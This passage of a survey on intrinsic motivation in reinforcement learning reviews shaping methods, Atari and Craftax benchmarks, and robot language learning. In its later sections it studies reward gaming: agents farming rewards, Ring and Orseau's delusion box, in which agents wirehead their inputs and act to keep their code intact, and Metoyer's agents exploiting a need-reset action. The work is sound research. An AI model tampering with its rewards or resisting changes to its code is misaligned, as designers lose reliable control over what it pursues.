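[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent can't change its starting state, so the first potential is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. The added reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. If episodes end, the agent can influence which state it ends in, so the designer sets the final potential to zero.

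For the box, let the potential Φ be the number of correct steps so far. With γ = 0.99, pulling the lever gives a reward of 0.99, turning the knob gives 0.98, and opening the lid gives −2 because the final potential is zero. After discounting, these rewards sum to zero. An agent that pulls the lever and then spoils the sequence gets 0.99 and then −1, which also sum to zero after discounting. The agent gets a hint after each correct step but can't gain reward by cycling through the same states. This method requires someone to know which states are promising, and a designer who knew that might not need curiosity.

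A curiosity bonus doesn't fit this form, because it depends on the agent's history. If the nth visit to a state earns 1/n, the same step can earn 1 today and 1/50 next week, so no fixed Φ(s) produces it. We could write the bonus as a difference of potentials anyway by defining Φ at each moment as minus the intrinsic return still to come, U:

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

But U depends on what the agent does next, so the term that was the same for every action now differs between actions, and the proof fails.

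### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues repair this by letting the agent keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode and then deducting them all. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), makes the final intrinsic reward

F′_last = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ ensures that the deduction, after discounting at the final step, exactly cancels the earlier bonuses. At any point in the episode, the remaining intrinsic return is therefore the negative of what the agent has already collected, adjusted for discounting. The agent's later actions can't change this amount, so the best policy for the task stays the best. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, which holds for ICM and RND but not for empowerment.

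Forbes and colleagues argue that the bonuses help the agent explore even though the deduction cancels them overall, because the deduction comes so late that the agent takes a long time to learn about it and follows the bonuses in the meantime. The method relies on the agent's value estimates being wrong for a while. The deduction can also be very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 in the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a penalty of about 615. To keep the agent from learning that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, a second version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the deduction is zero on average.

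They tested both versions in DoorKey, a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a position in the episode. The table gives the number of training steps needed and the average episode length afterwards.

| What the agent learned from | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
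|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Failed | Failed |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Failed | Failed |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

The averaged version helped most when the bonus was large enough to often distort the task. With the smallest bonus, it learned more slowly than the ordinary one, perhaps because the agent discovered the deduction before it had solved the puzzle. The plain version has the same guarantee but failed completely in two settings, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything. The significance tests used only the last 1,000 data points of training, so they can't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

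### Potentials that count knowledge

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that what an agent learns in an episode doesn't lose its value when the episode ends, so a deduction at that point makes little sense for a reward meant to measure information. They use a Bayes-adaptive model, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. A potential can then depend on the whole history, h:

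F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})

They prove two guarantees. The first concerns meta-learning, where an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm. Adding reward based on a potential function of the history never changes which learning algorithm is best on average for the tasks in question, and no other form of added reward guarantees this in every case.

They illustrated it with a choice between two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a budget of ten pulls. The first lever to pay out is usually the better one. The outer algorithm found a good strategy sooner when they used the number of pulls of that lever as a potential. When they used the number itself as a reward, the algorithm settled on a strategy that kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one.

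The second guarantee covers ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also requires that the potential be bounded and never fall during training. Such a potential can rise by any given amount only a limited number of times, so its effect on the choice of policy eventually becomes as small as we like. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which paid out, the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, which meets both conditions. It made the agent try more levers, and the agent still settled on the right one. An agent rewarded for varied choices kept switching away from the right lever to collect its bonus.

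The hill-climbing task Mountain Car shows how much depends on the choice of potential. Lidayan and colleagues tried three rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- Paying for the current distance made the car avoid the goal, since reaching it ended the payments.
- Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that problem but didn't speed up learning. The car lost reward whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain momentum.
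- Using the greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner.

Prediction error can fall as well as rise, so it doesn't meet the second guarantee's conditions. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two parts. One is an ordinary potential equal to the error of a frozen model, which attracts the agent to new states. The other is the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching a noisy television can't raise indefinitely. The designer has to do this conversion by hand for each reward, and the guarantee may take a long time to hold.

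### Letting the task set the weight

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and adjust its weight. They train a mixed policy on both rewards, subject to the constraint that it earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task alone. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), turns the constraint into a multiplier α:

r = (1 + α) · r_ext + r_int

This is equivalent to setting β = 1/(1 + α), so α = 9 means β = 0.1. EIPO also trains a second policy on the task reward alone. It lowers α when the mixed policy earns more task reward than the second policy, a sign that the bonus is helping, and raises α when the mixed policy earns less. The two policies take turns gathering data, and each also learns from the other's data, which works only while they behave similarly.

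Satisfying the constraint exactly would guarantee the best possible task performance. But the best policy's task reward is unknown, so EIPO compares the mixed policy with the current task policy instead. If both policies are stuck in the same poor strategy, the comparison won't reveal it.

In the 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND beat training on the score alone with probability 0.65, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND. It also beat a linear decay with probability 0.59. In the games where RND was already an improvement, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's but well within the margin of error, so most of the benefit probably came from avoiding harm in the other games. With ICM, the gains were less consistent, possibly because α's starting value and rate of change also need tuning.

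### Does the behaviour really stay the same?

A guarantee about the best policy matters only if training gets close to that policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues checked this in MiniGrid with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), an extension of PBIM introduced in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They chose mostly puzzles that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they had normal behaviour to compare with. They then measured how differently two trained agents spread their time over the grid:

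divergence = (1/N) × sum over squares of |S − S′|

S and S′ are the numbers of steps, out of N = 5,000, that the two agents spent on a square. The result is 0 if the numbers match on every square and 2 if the agents have no visited squares in common. The table gives the divergence from an agent trained without a bonus, first for the ordinary bonus and then for the bonus with GRM.

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
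|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Random behaviour (entropy) | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of an agent trained without a bonus in only five of the twelve cases. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies to agents that have finished learning. A difference from the agent trained without a bonus also isn't always bad. In the empty room, that agent sometimes took a route with extra turns, while the entropy bonus led to an almost perfect route. Two agents trained identically from different random starts would also behave differently, and without a measure of that variation it is hard to know how much of the difference the bonuses caused.

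The task results were mixed as well. In the four rooms, every ordinary bonus lowered the average reward. In the two-door puzzle, agents rewarded for visit counts learned a good policy in all ten runs, but in only seven when the bonus was combined with GRM. In a larger version of DoorKey, the agent without a bonus never solved the task, while agents rewarded for visit counts solved it in four runs out of ten without GRM and six with it.

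## How well do these rewards work when tested?

The best-known tests of these rewards used Atari games. Between 2018 and 2020, agents went from below-average play at *Montezuma's Revenge* to beating the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual set. These results show how much the outcome depends on the game and on the rest of the agent.

### History: 54 environments without a task reward

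*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents in 54 environments on prediction error alone, without a task reward or an end-of-game signal. The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The study used the game score only to judge the result.

The curious agents outscored an agent that acts randomly in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-model features, and in 70% when they used random features. Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that learned from 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

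*Breakout* shows why this can happen. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each brick scores points, and the remaining pattern gets more complicated as bricks disappear. Losing the last life brings back the complete, familiar wall. Curiosity therefore encourages the agent to hit bricks and stay alive, which also leads to a high score.

The researchers suggest that this is common because designers build games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. If so, games are a more favourable test for curiosity than a task like warehouse work, where a robot may see nothing new when it does its job well.

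Even among games, curiosity does not always lead to a high score. The curious agents scored lower than random play in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. In *Pong*, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke down and changed the background colours at random. Score is therefore an unreliable measure of exploration, since an agent can explore thoroughly without earning points.

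The researchers also added curiosity to the task reward in five games with sparse rewards, using an untuned weight of 0.01. The average score rose in four games and fell in *Private Eye*. In *Venture*, it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416 over three runs, which is what we would see if only one run scored any points.

### History: the scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*

| Agent | Average score |
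|---|---|
| Prediction error as bonus (2018) | 400 |
| No bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random Network Distillation (2018) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with information about the game | 1,731,645 |

Burda and colleagues' Random Network Distillation (RND) was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its agents trained on about two billion frames. RND also helped greatly in *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but it made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and its agents found no positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

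The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation did worse than the agent with no bonus. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game used sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, so at the edge of a room the agent could not predict whether its next step would carry it across. Sticky actions happen everywhere in a game, but they can still trap an agent where one extra step changes the whole screen.

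Burda and colleagues also counted rooms, which measures coverage but gives little evidence of whether an agent can combine what it finds in them. An agent with no task reward found 21 of the 24 rooms of the first level in one run. Finishing the level also requires saving keys. There are four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can explore the consequences of short-term decisions but cannot manage plans this long.

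Go-Explore, which returns to stored places before exploring further, scored far higher without any curiosity reward. When Ecoffet and colleagues also used room, position, level and keys held to group those places, it beat the human record of 1.2 million points. In this game, returning to promising places evidently helped more than a better bonus.

### History: Agent57

The first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games did use an intrinsic reward. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built on an earlier method called Never Give Up, which multiplies two kinds of novelty:

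r_int = r_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here r_episode is large when an observation differs from those earlier in the same episode, and α is an RND bonus that fades over training. If r_episode is 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.6 where α = 3 and 0.2 where α = 0.5, because the multiplier never falls below 1. This minimum also makes a familiar room rewarding again in each new episode.

Agent57 learns 32 policies, with weights β from 0 to 0.3 and different discount factors. A bandit algorithm chooses one for each episode based on their recent scores. To test the effect of this choice alone, the researchers gave an agent with no intrinsic reward a similar bandit, which could choose only the discount factor. That agent beat the human benchmark in 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57.

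The intrinsic reward mattered mainly in a few games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two variants without it scored 567 and 1,665, while three variants with it scored between 7,620 and 11,540. In *Pitfall!*, the two variants without it scored zero.

These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark in *Skiing*, the last game it passed, and it played without sticky actions, which Ecoffet and colleagues regard as an easier test. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also reported the highest average reached at any point in training, which overstates how well an agent plays if its performance goes up and down.

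An agent that scores poorly early in training can score very well later, so a short test can be misleading. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game *Alien*, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after one billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A newer agent reached 41,000 after only 200 million frames.

### History: the wider Atari set

Most of these papers changed the bonus, the learning algorithm and the length of training together. To isolate the bonus, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, added each of several bonuses separately to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. They compared RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and two versions of a pseudo-count with simple ε-greedy exploration.

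A pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen similar images. A density model gives the current image a probability ρ, then trains on it once and gives it a new probability ρ′. The estimated count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 1/√N. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the count is 1.94 and the bonus 0.72. An image the model already knows well hardly changes its probability, so it has a high count and earns little.

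In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and the two older pseudo-count methods all scored about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and in *Gravitar* ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. The only method that improved on ε-greedy somewhat consistently adds random noise to the agent's network and uses no bonus.

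To check whether the results came from tuning the bonuses for the wrong game, Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one pseudo-count on five easier games. The overall results stayed the same. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, except for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

They suspect that Rainbow already provides some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and trains more often on the steps it can learn most from, so it can learn a lot from a rare reward without reaching it again. The label "hard to explore" also comes from work with a weaker agent. *Freeway* has that label, yet Rainbow with ε-greedy scored 33.4 out of a maximum of 34 after 50 million frames.

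The comparison is somewhat unfair to RND as a complete method. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) say in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they used only the RND bonus, without the techniques that had proved critical to its performance. Those techniques, which included separate value estimates and a higher discount factor for the task, might have helped the other bonuses too. But the study's result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' comparison on 61 games, in which RND beat training on the score alone about half the time.

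### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

A transfer test directly measures whether an agent has learned anything it can use for a new task, which score and coverage don't show. The agent first explores without a task and then has to perform one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It tests 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, based on the DreamerV3 system, and sorts them into three families.

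| Family | Rewards | What the agent is paid for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress | Plain prediction error, ICM, RND, disagreement, Never Give Up |
| Entropy | 4 | Reaching states unlike those it has stored | Distance to the nearest stored states |
| Competency | 11 | Actions or skills whose effects it can tell apart | Empowerment, DIAYN, DADS |

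The agent works as follows:

1. It explores, and stores what it observes.
2. A world model trains on the stored experience. It summarises the past in a hidden state and can imagine what would happen over the next 15 steps.
3. The exploration policy trains on these imagined steps, using the intrinsic reward.
4. A separate task policy also trains in imagination, using predictions of the task reward.

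The intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects, so if one reward leads to better task performance than another, the difference should come from that experience. Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learns its hidden state. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct each observation, while two alternatives learn to match or predict a compact description of it.

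The tests used two main settings. The first was a set of 25 simulated movement tasks, such as walking, in which the agent observed its body through sensors and explored for a million steps. The second was Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images, gathers materials and makes tools. The agent explored Craftax for five million steps. Craftax is harder to plan in because many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent must find the materials for a stone pickaxe before it can make one.

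### Performance without practice

The first test was "zero-shot", meaning the task policy had to perform the task without any practice. The agent had seen some task rewards while exploring, and a separate network had learned to predict them, but those rewards could not influence its exploration or its world model.

In the movement tasks, many of the intrinsic rewards led to the same performance as training on the task itself. In Craftax, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, though it stood out less in the movement tasks. It used the world model's hidden state directly, without the special features that ICM learns, so a good world model may make such features unnecessary. But Keller and colleagues did not test it with a distraction like the noisy television, so we can't tell whether it would cope with one.

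Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration in the movement tasks gave no benefit in Craftax. Images seem to be part of the problem for competency rewards. In one test, a simulated walker explored in an environment meant for standing, and then had to stand, walk and run. When it used a camera instead of body sensors, competency rewards did much worse, while curiosity and entropy rewards still did well. Competency rewards depend on estimates of mutual information, and Keller and colleagues suspect that these estimates become poor when observations are large.

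The test also leaves out much of what competency rewards are for. Methods such as DIAYN and DADS produce a set of skills, but the task policy could not use them because it inherited only the world model and the stored experience. The weak results are evidence that these rewards lead to less useful data, but they don't show much about the value of the skills.

Transfer results also depend on the choice of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, RND led to complete success at the microwave task, but no reward enabled the agent to open a hinged cabinet. Only one reward led to any success with a burner, in 20% of attempts.

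### Performance after some practice

In a second test, called "few-shot", Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but started a new task policy. After training briefly in imagination, the agent practised the task for 500,000 steps in Craftax or 200,000 with the walker.

Never Give Up did best in Craftax, scoring 15.8 compared with 5.9 for an agent that had not explored first. An agent trained only on the task needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as many task steps as the agent that explored first. But that agent also used five million steps to explore, for a total of 5.5 million. Exploring first is therefore more efficient only if the same world model is reused for several tasks or if exploration steps are easy to collect.

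The next table shows the gain from exploring first, averaged over nine combinations of setting and world model. The gains are percentages of a task-trained agent's score.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | +25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | +23.8 |
| RND | Curiosity | +20.1 |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7 |
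| ICM | Curiosity | +12.8 |
| APT variant | Entropy | −1.7 |

The methods in the top and bottom rows both reward the agent for being far from the most similar states in memory. They differ in how they learn to describe states and in which states they compare. These differences affected the results more than the choice between most of the curiosity rewards.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and averaged the four best rewards in each family, using the world model that suited that family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. This method favours large families. The curiosity average leaves out the five weakest of nine rewards, while the entropy average includes all four. Competency has eleven rewards, so family size doesn't explain its low score.

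They attribute the success of Never Give Up in Craftax to its memory of both the current episode and all of training. This explanation is less certain because, while the exploration policy trained in imagination, their version of the reward compared each state only with earlier states in the same 15-step imagined sequence. Their version also trained one exploration policy instead of a family of policies. Several other rewards in the study were also adapted or simplified, so a low rank may reflect the version tested.

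The amount of training in imagination also affected the results. For the walker with camera input, more of this training improved performance before and after practice. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the score before practice but made the agent worse at learning from practice. At 500,000 updates, the score before practice improved no further and the agent became much worse at learning from practice. The policy may have become fixed on what worked in an incomplete model of the game. Two studies of the same intrinsic reward could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one tested the agent immediately and the other let it practise first.

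### Curiosity and language in a simulated robot

Transfer can also mean following instructions that the agent has never practised. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot that had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a small camera. In each episode, the robot had 30 steps to carry out a command such as "push red cube" in a room with two objects.

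Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of these commands and tested them on the other 120. Each robot received a task reward for carrying out the command, and intrinsic rewards for random movement and curiosity. The curiosity reward was the hidden-state kind the same researchers had used in their maze experiments. Whenever a robot achieved any possible goal, even the wrong one, a second voice named what it had done.

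The researchers compared robots with no curiosity, robots with curiosity about sight, touch and arm position, and robots with curiosity about the second voice as well. Success on the untrained commands rose with each addition. Ten robots with full curiosity averaged 85%. They learned to watch an object first, then to approach it, and only later to push it, which requires the earlier skills.

Curiosity was probably unusually helpful here because the voice spoke only when the robot achieved one of the possible goals. A robot that was curious about the voice therefore had a reason to achieve goals, including ones nobody had asked for. Well-designed games also link new information to success.

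With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three objects, success on untrained commands fell to 25%. Tinker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a larger set of combinations helps robots to generalise. But they always trained on a third of the commands, so these robots had only 16 to learn from instead of 60. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effect of the number of training commands.

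In a final experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" required the robot to go near the green pole, and the other way round. The robots carried out the swapped commands in 50% of attempts on average, and individual robots ranged from 15% to 90%. Seven of the ten first improved, then got worse and finally recovered, much as children may say "went", switch to "goed" and later return to "went". The researchers examined the hidden states of one robot and found that, in the middle of training, it represented each swapped command like the other commands with the same verb. It had apparently learned the general rule and was applying it too widely.

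## Can an agent collect the reward without the behaviour it was meant to encourage?

A designer who rewards an agent for picking up a key hopes it will then unlock a door. The agent may instead keep dropping the key and picking it up again, earning the reward each time. Repeating a rewarded event in the world only for its reward is called farming. Wireheading means obtaining reward by tampering with the reward function or its inputs. A robot rewarded for a full battery would be wireheading if it changed the reading on its battery gauge while the battery stayed flat. In farming, the rewarded event really happens. By these definitions, an agent that keeps changing the channel on a noisy television is farming, since the pictures it fails to predict are really there.

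### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that makes wireheading as easy as possible. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and writes a small program, d. The environment produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o). The program passes every observation through unaltered until the agent changes it.

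The agents in this thought experiment have unlimited computing power. Each one considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights them by prior probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ mainly in what counts as utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
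| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal has been reached | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. It therefore uses the box once

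p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be 67% sure before it switches, and if r̄ is 0.9, 91% sure, so doing well at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay. Opening the real box in our room takes three actions, but faking the sight of an open box takes only one, so the agent would fake it once p exceeded 2¹⁻³, or 1/4. The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box to make a dark room for itself wherever it is. Both agents blind themselves by replacing what they would have seen. The reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

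The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from reading the output of a program it wrote. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that such an agent can't put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows what it would put there. The agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments that still fit its history h. While the delusion box blocks its view, the agent can at best conclude that it is in some environment with a delusion box. To rule out more environments, it has to observe the real environment.

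Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments rather than full proofs. The result about knowledge applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It has fixed its reward at 1, so only losing its code could lower that reward. The prediction-seeking agent needs information to avoid danger, but new information brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to survive, but survival alone gives it no utility. They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

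### Knowledge-seeking in a random world

That agent works only in deterministic worlds. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which one could regard as another form of self-delusion. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trace the mistake to the way the agent calculates the probability of an observation e:

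ξ(e) = sum over environments ν of w(ν) · ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's current probability that ν is the true environment, and ν(e) is the probability that ν would produce e. An observation can be improbable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment is random. In a deterministic environment, ν(e) is always 0 or 1, so only the agent's uncertainty can make an observation improbable. In a random environment, an agent that seeks improbable observations is drawn to those that are improbable for either reason.

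In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore used information gain as the agent's utility, which here is the fall in the uncertainty of the weights w. Randomness that the agent already knows about leaves the weights unchanged, so it adds no utility. They show that this agent does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. According to Viteri and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that the agent learns to predict what would follow from actions it doesn't take. This result covers only what the agent could still do from its present position, not opportunities already lost, such as the one-time inspection in the alarm environment.

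*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent eventually act optimally in any deterministic computable world. Aslanides and colleagues compared them in a 10-by-10 maze with a dispenser that paid out at random. When the agents were unsure only of the dispenser's location, those that sought improbable observations found it and stayed there, because its payouts were the only randomness left. The agent that sought information moved on and explored slightly more. When the maze's layout was also unknown, it explored much more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had covered over 90% of the maze by step 440. This behaviour fits the agent's utility function, but not the aim of a designer who wanted the payouts.

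### A reward with a ceiling

Another possible defence is to limit how much intrinsic reward an agent can collect, so that cheating never yields more reward than the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a homeostatic reward, which rewards the agent for moving its internal needs towards a set level. The main task was DoorKey, the MiniGrid key-and-door puzzle, with a limit of 640 steps. An agent that succeeds quickly receives a task reward of nearly 1.

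The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object resets the need to grasp to 0, and opening or closing a door resets the need to open to 0. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the intrinsic reward is the decrease in D.

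In half of the DoorKey comparison, an action that normally does nothing instead reset all three needs to zero. The discounted rewards add up as they do for Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, with one more term because the episode ends after T steps:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

No drive can be negative, so no term after D₀ can raise the total. The return therefore cannot exceed D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however the agent behaves. This bound still holds with the reset, because zero is an ordinary value of D. If the agent resets its needs at the start, it earns the whole 0.75 at once. If it then waits 100 steps with g = 1/160, the needs reach 0.625 and the drive reaches 1.17. Resetting again earns 1.17, but the agent lost the same amount while the needs were growing.

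An episode that fails the task can thus earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer worked out short solutions for 200 DoorKey layouts and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on each by pressing the reset once or twice and also solving the task, so the best policy tampers a little and still reaches the goal.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy according to how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. An optional step, normalisation, rescales these differences within each small batch of experience. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent learned to solve the task.

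| Task, growth of needs, normalisation | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, total | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor (another key-and-door puzzle), 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With normalisation on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20. Adding the reset as well, which let the agent satisfy a need by itself, lowered it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone.

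### Why this is a failure of learning

The agents with a reset pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate, while a random policy would press it on 14%. Their overall behaviour stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually ran out of time. When Metoyer replayed the final policies, they collected 93% to 96% of the ceiling on intrinsic reward and almost no reward from the task.

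In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once during training, usually very early. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent presses the reset so often that it already collects most of the available intrinsic reward. Each press gives immediate relief, while the agent reaches the goal rarely and by accident, so the learning algorithm mostly adjusts when to press. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

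The calculation of the best policy assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, but the real agents saw only a 7-by-7 area. This difference is unlikely to be the cause, because the agents without a reset had the same limited view and, at the slower growth rate, all learned to finish in about 20 steps. The task reward for finishing that quickly is about 0.80 after discounting, which is already more than the maximum return from failing. An agent with a reset could have finished as quickly by ignoring the reset.

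Charging for the reset solved the problem in DoorKey:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, it loses 0.91, roughly what it can gain from meeting its needs, but with a penalty of 0.1 it loses 9.1. This may explain why the change was so sharp, though Metoyer tested no penalties in between.

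Farming, which Metoyer studied in agents without a reset, was also a poor way for an agent to earn intrinsic reward. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At an even faster rate, farming agents spent about half of their actions picking things up and dropping them. This kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, so the agents' intrinsic return was below −1. When Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for each event, with no ceiling, farming was an effective way to earn reward, and all 20 agents did it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode.

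Metoyer recorded the predictions in advance, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Some of the failures help to explain the results:

- A formula for how tempting farming should be implied that a lower discount factor would nearly end it. Seven of ten agents farmed, the same as before.
- If agents farmed because they had not yet found the goal, starting them near it should have helped. Ten of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.
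- Needs that grow back were supposed to hurry the agent along. Needs that never grew back worked about as well, so the benefit came from paying once for each subgoal.
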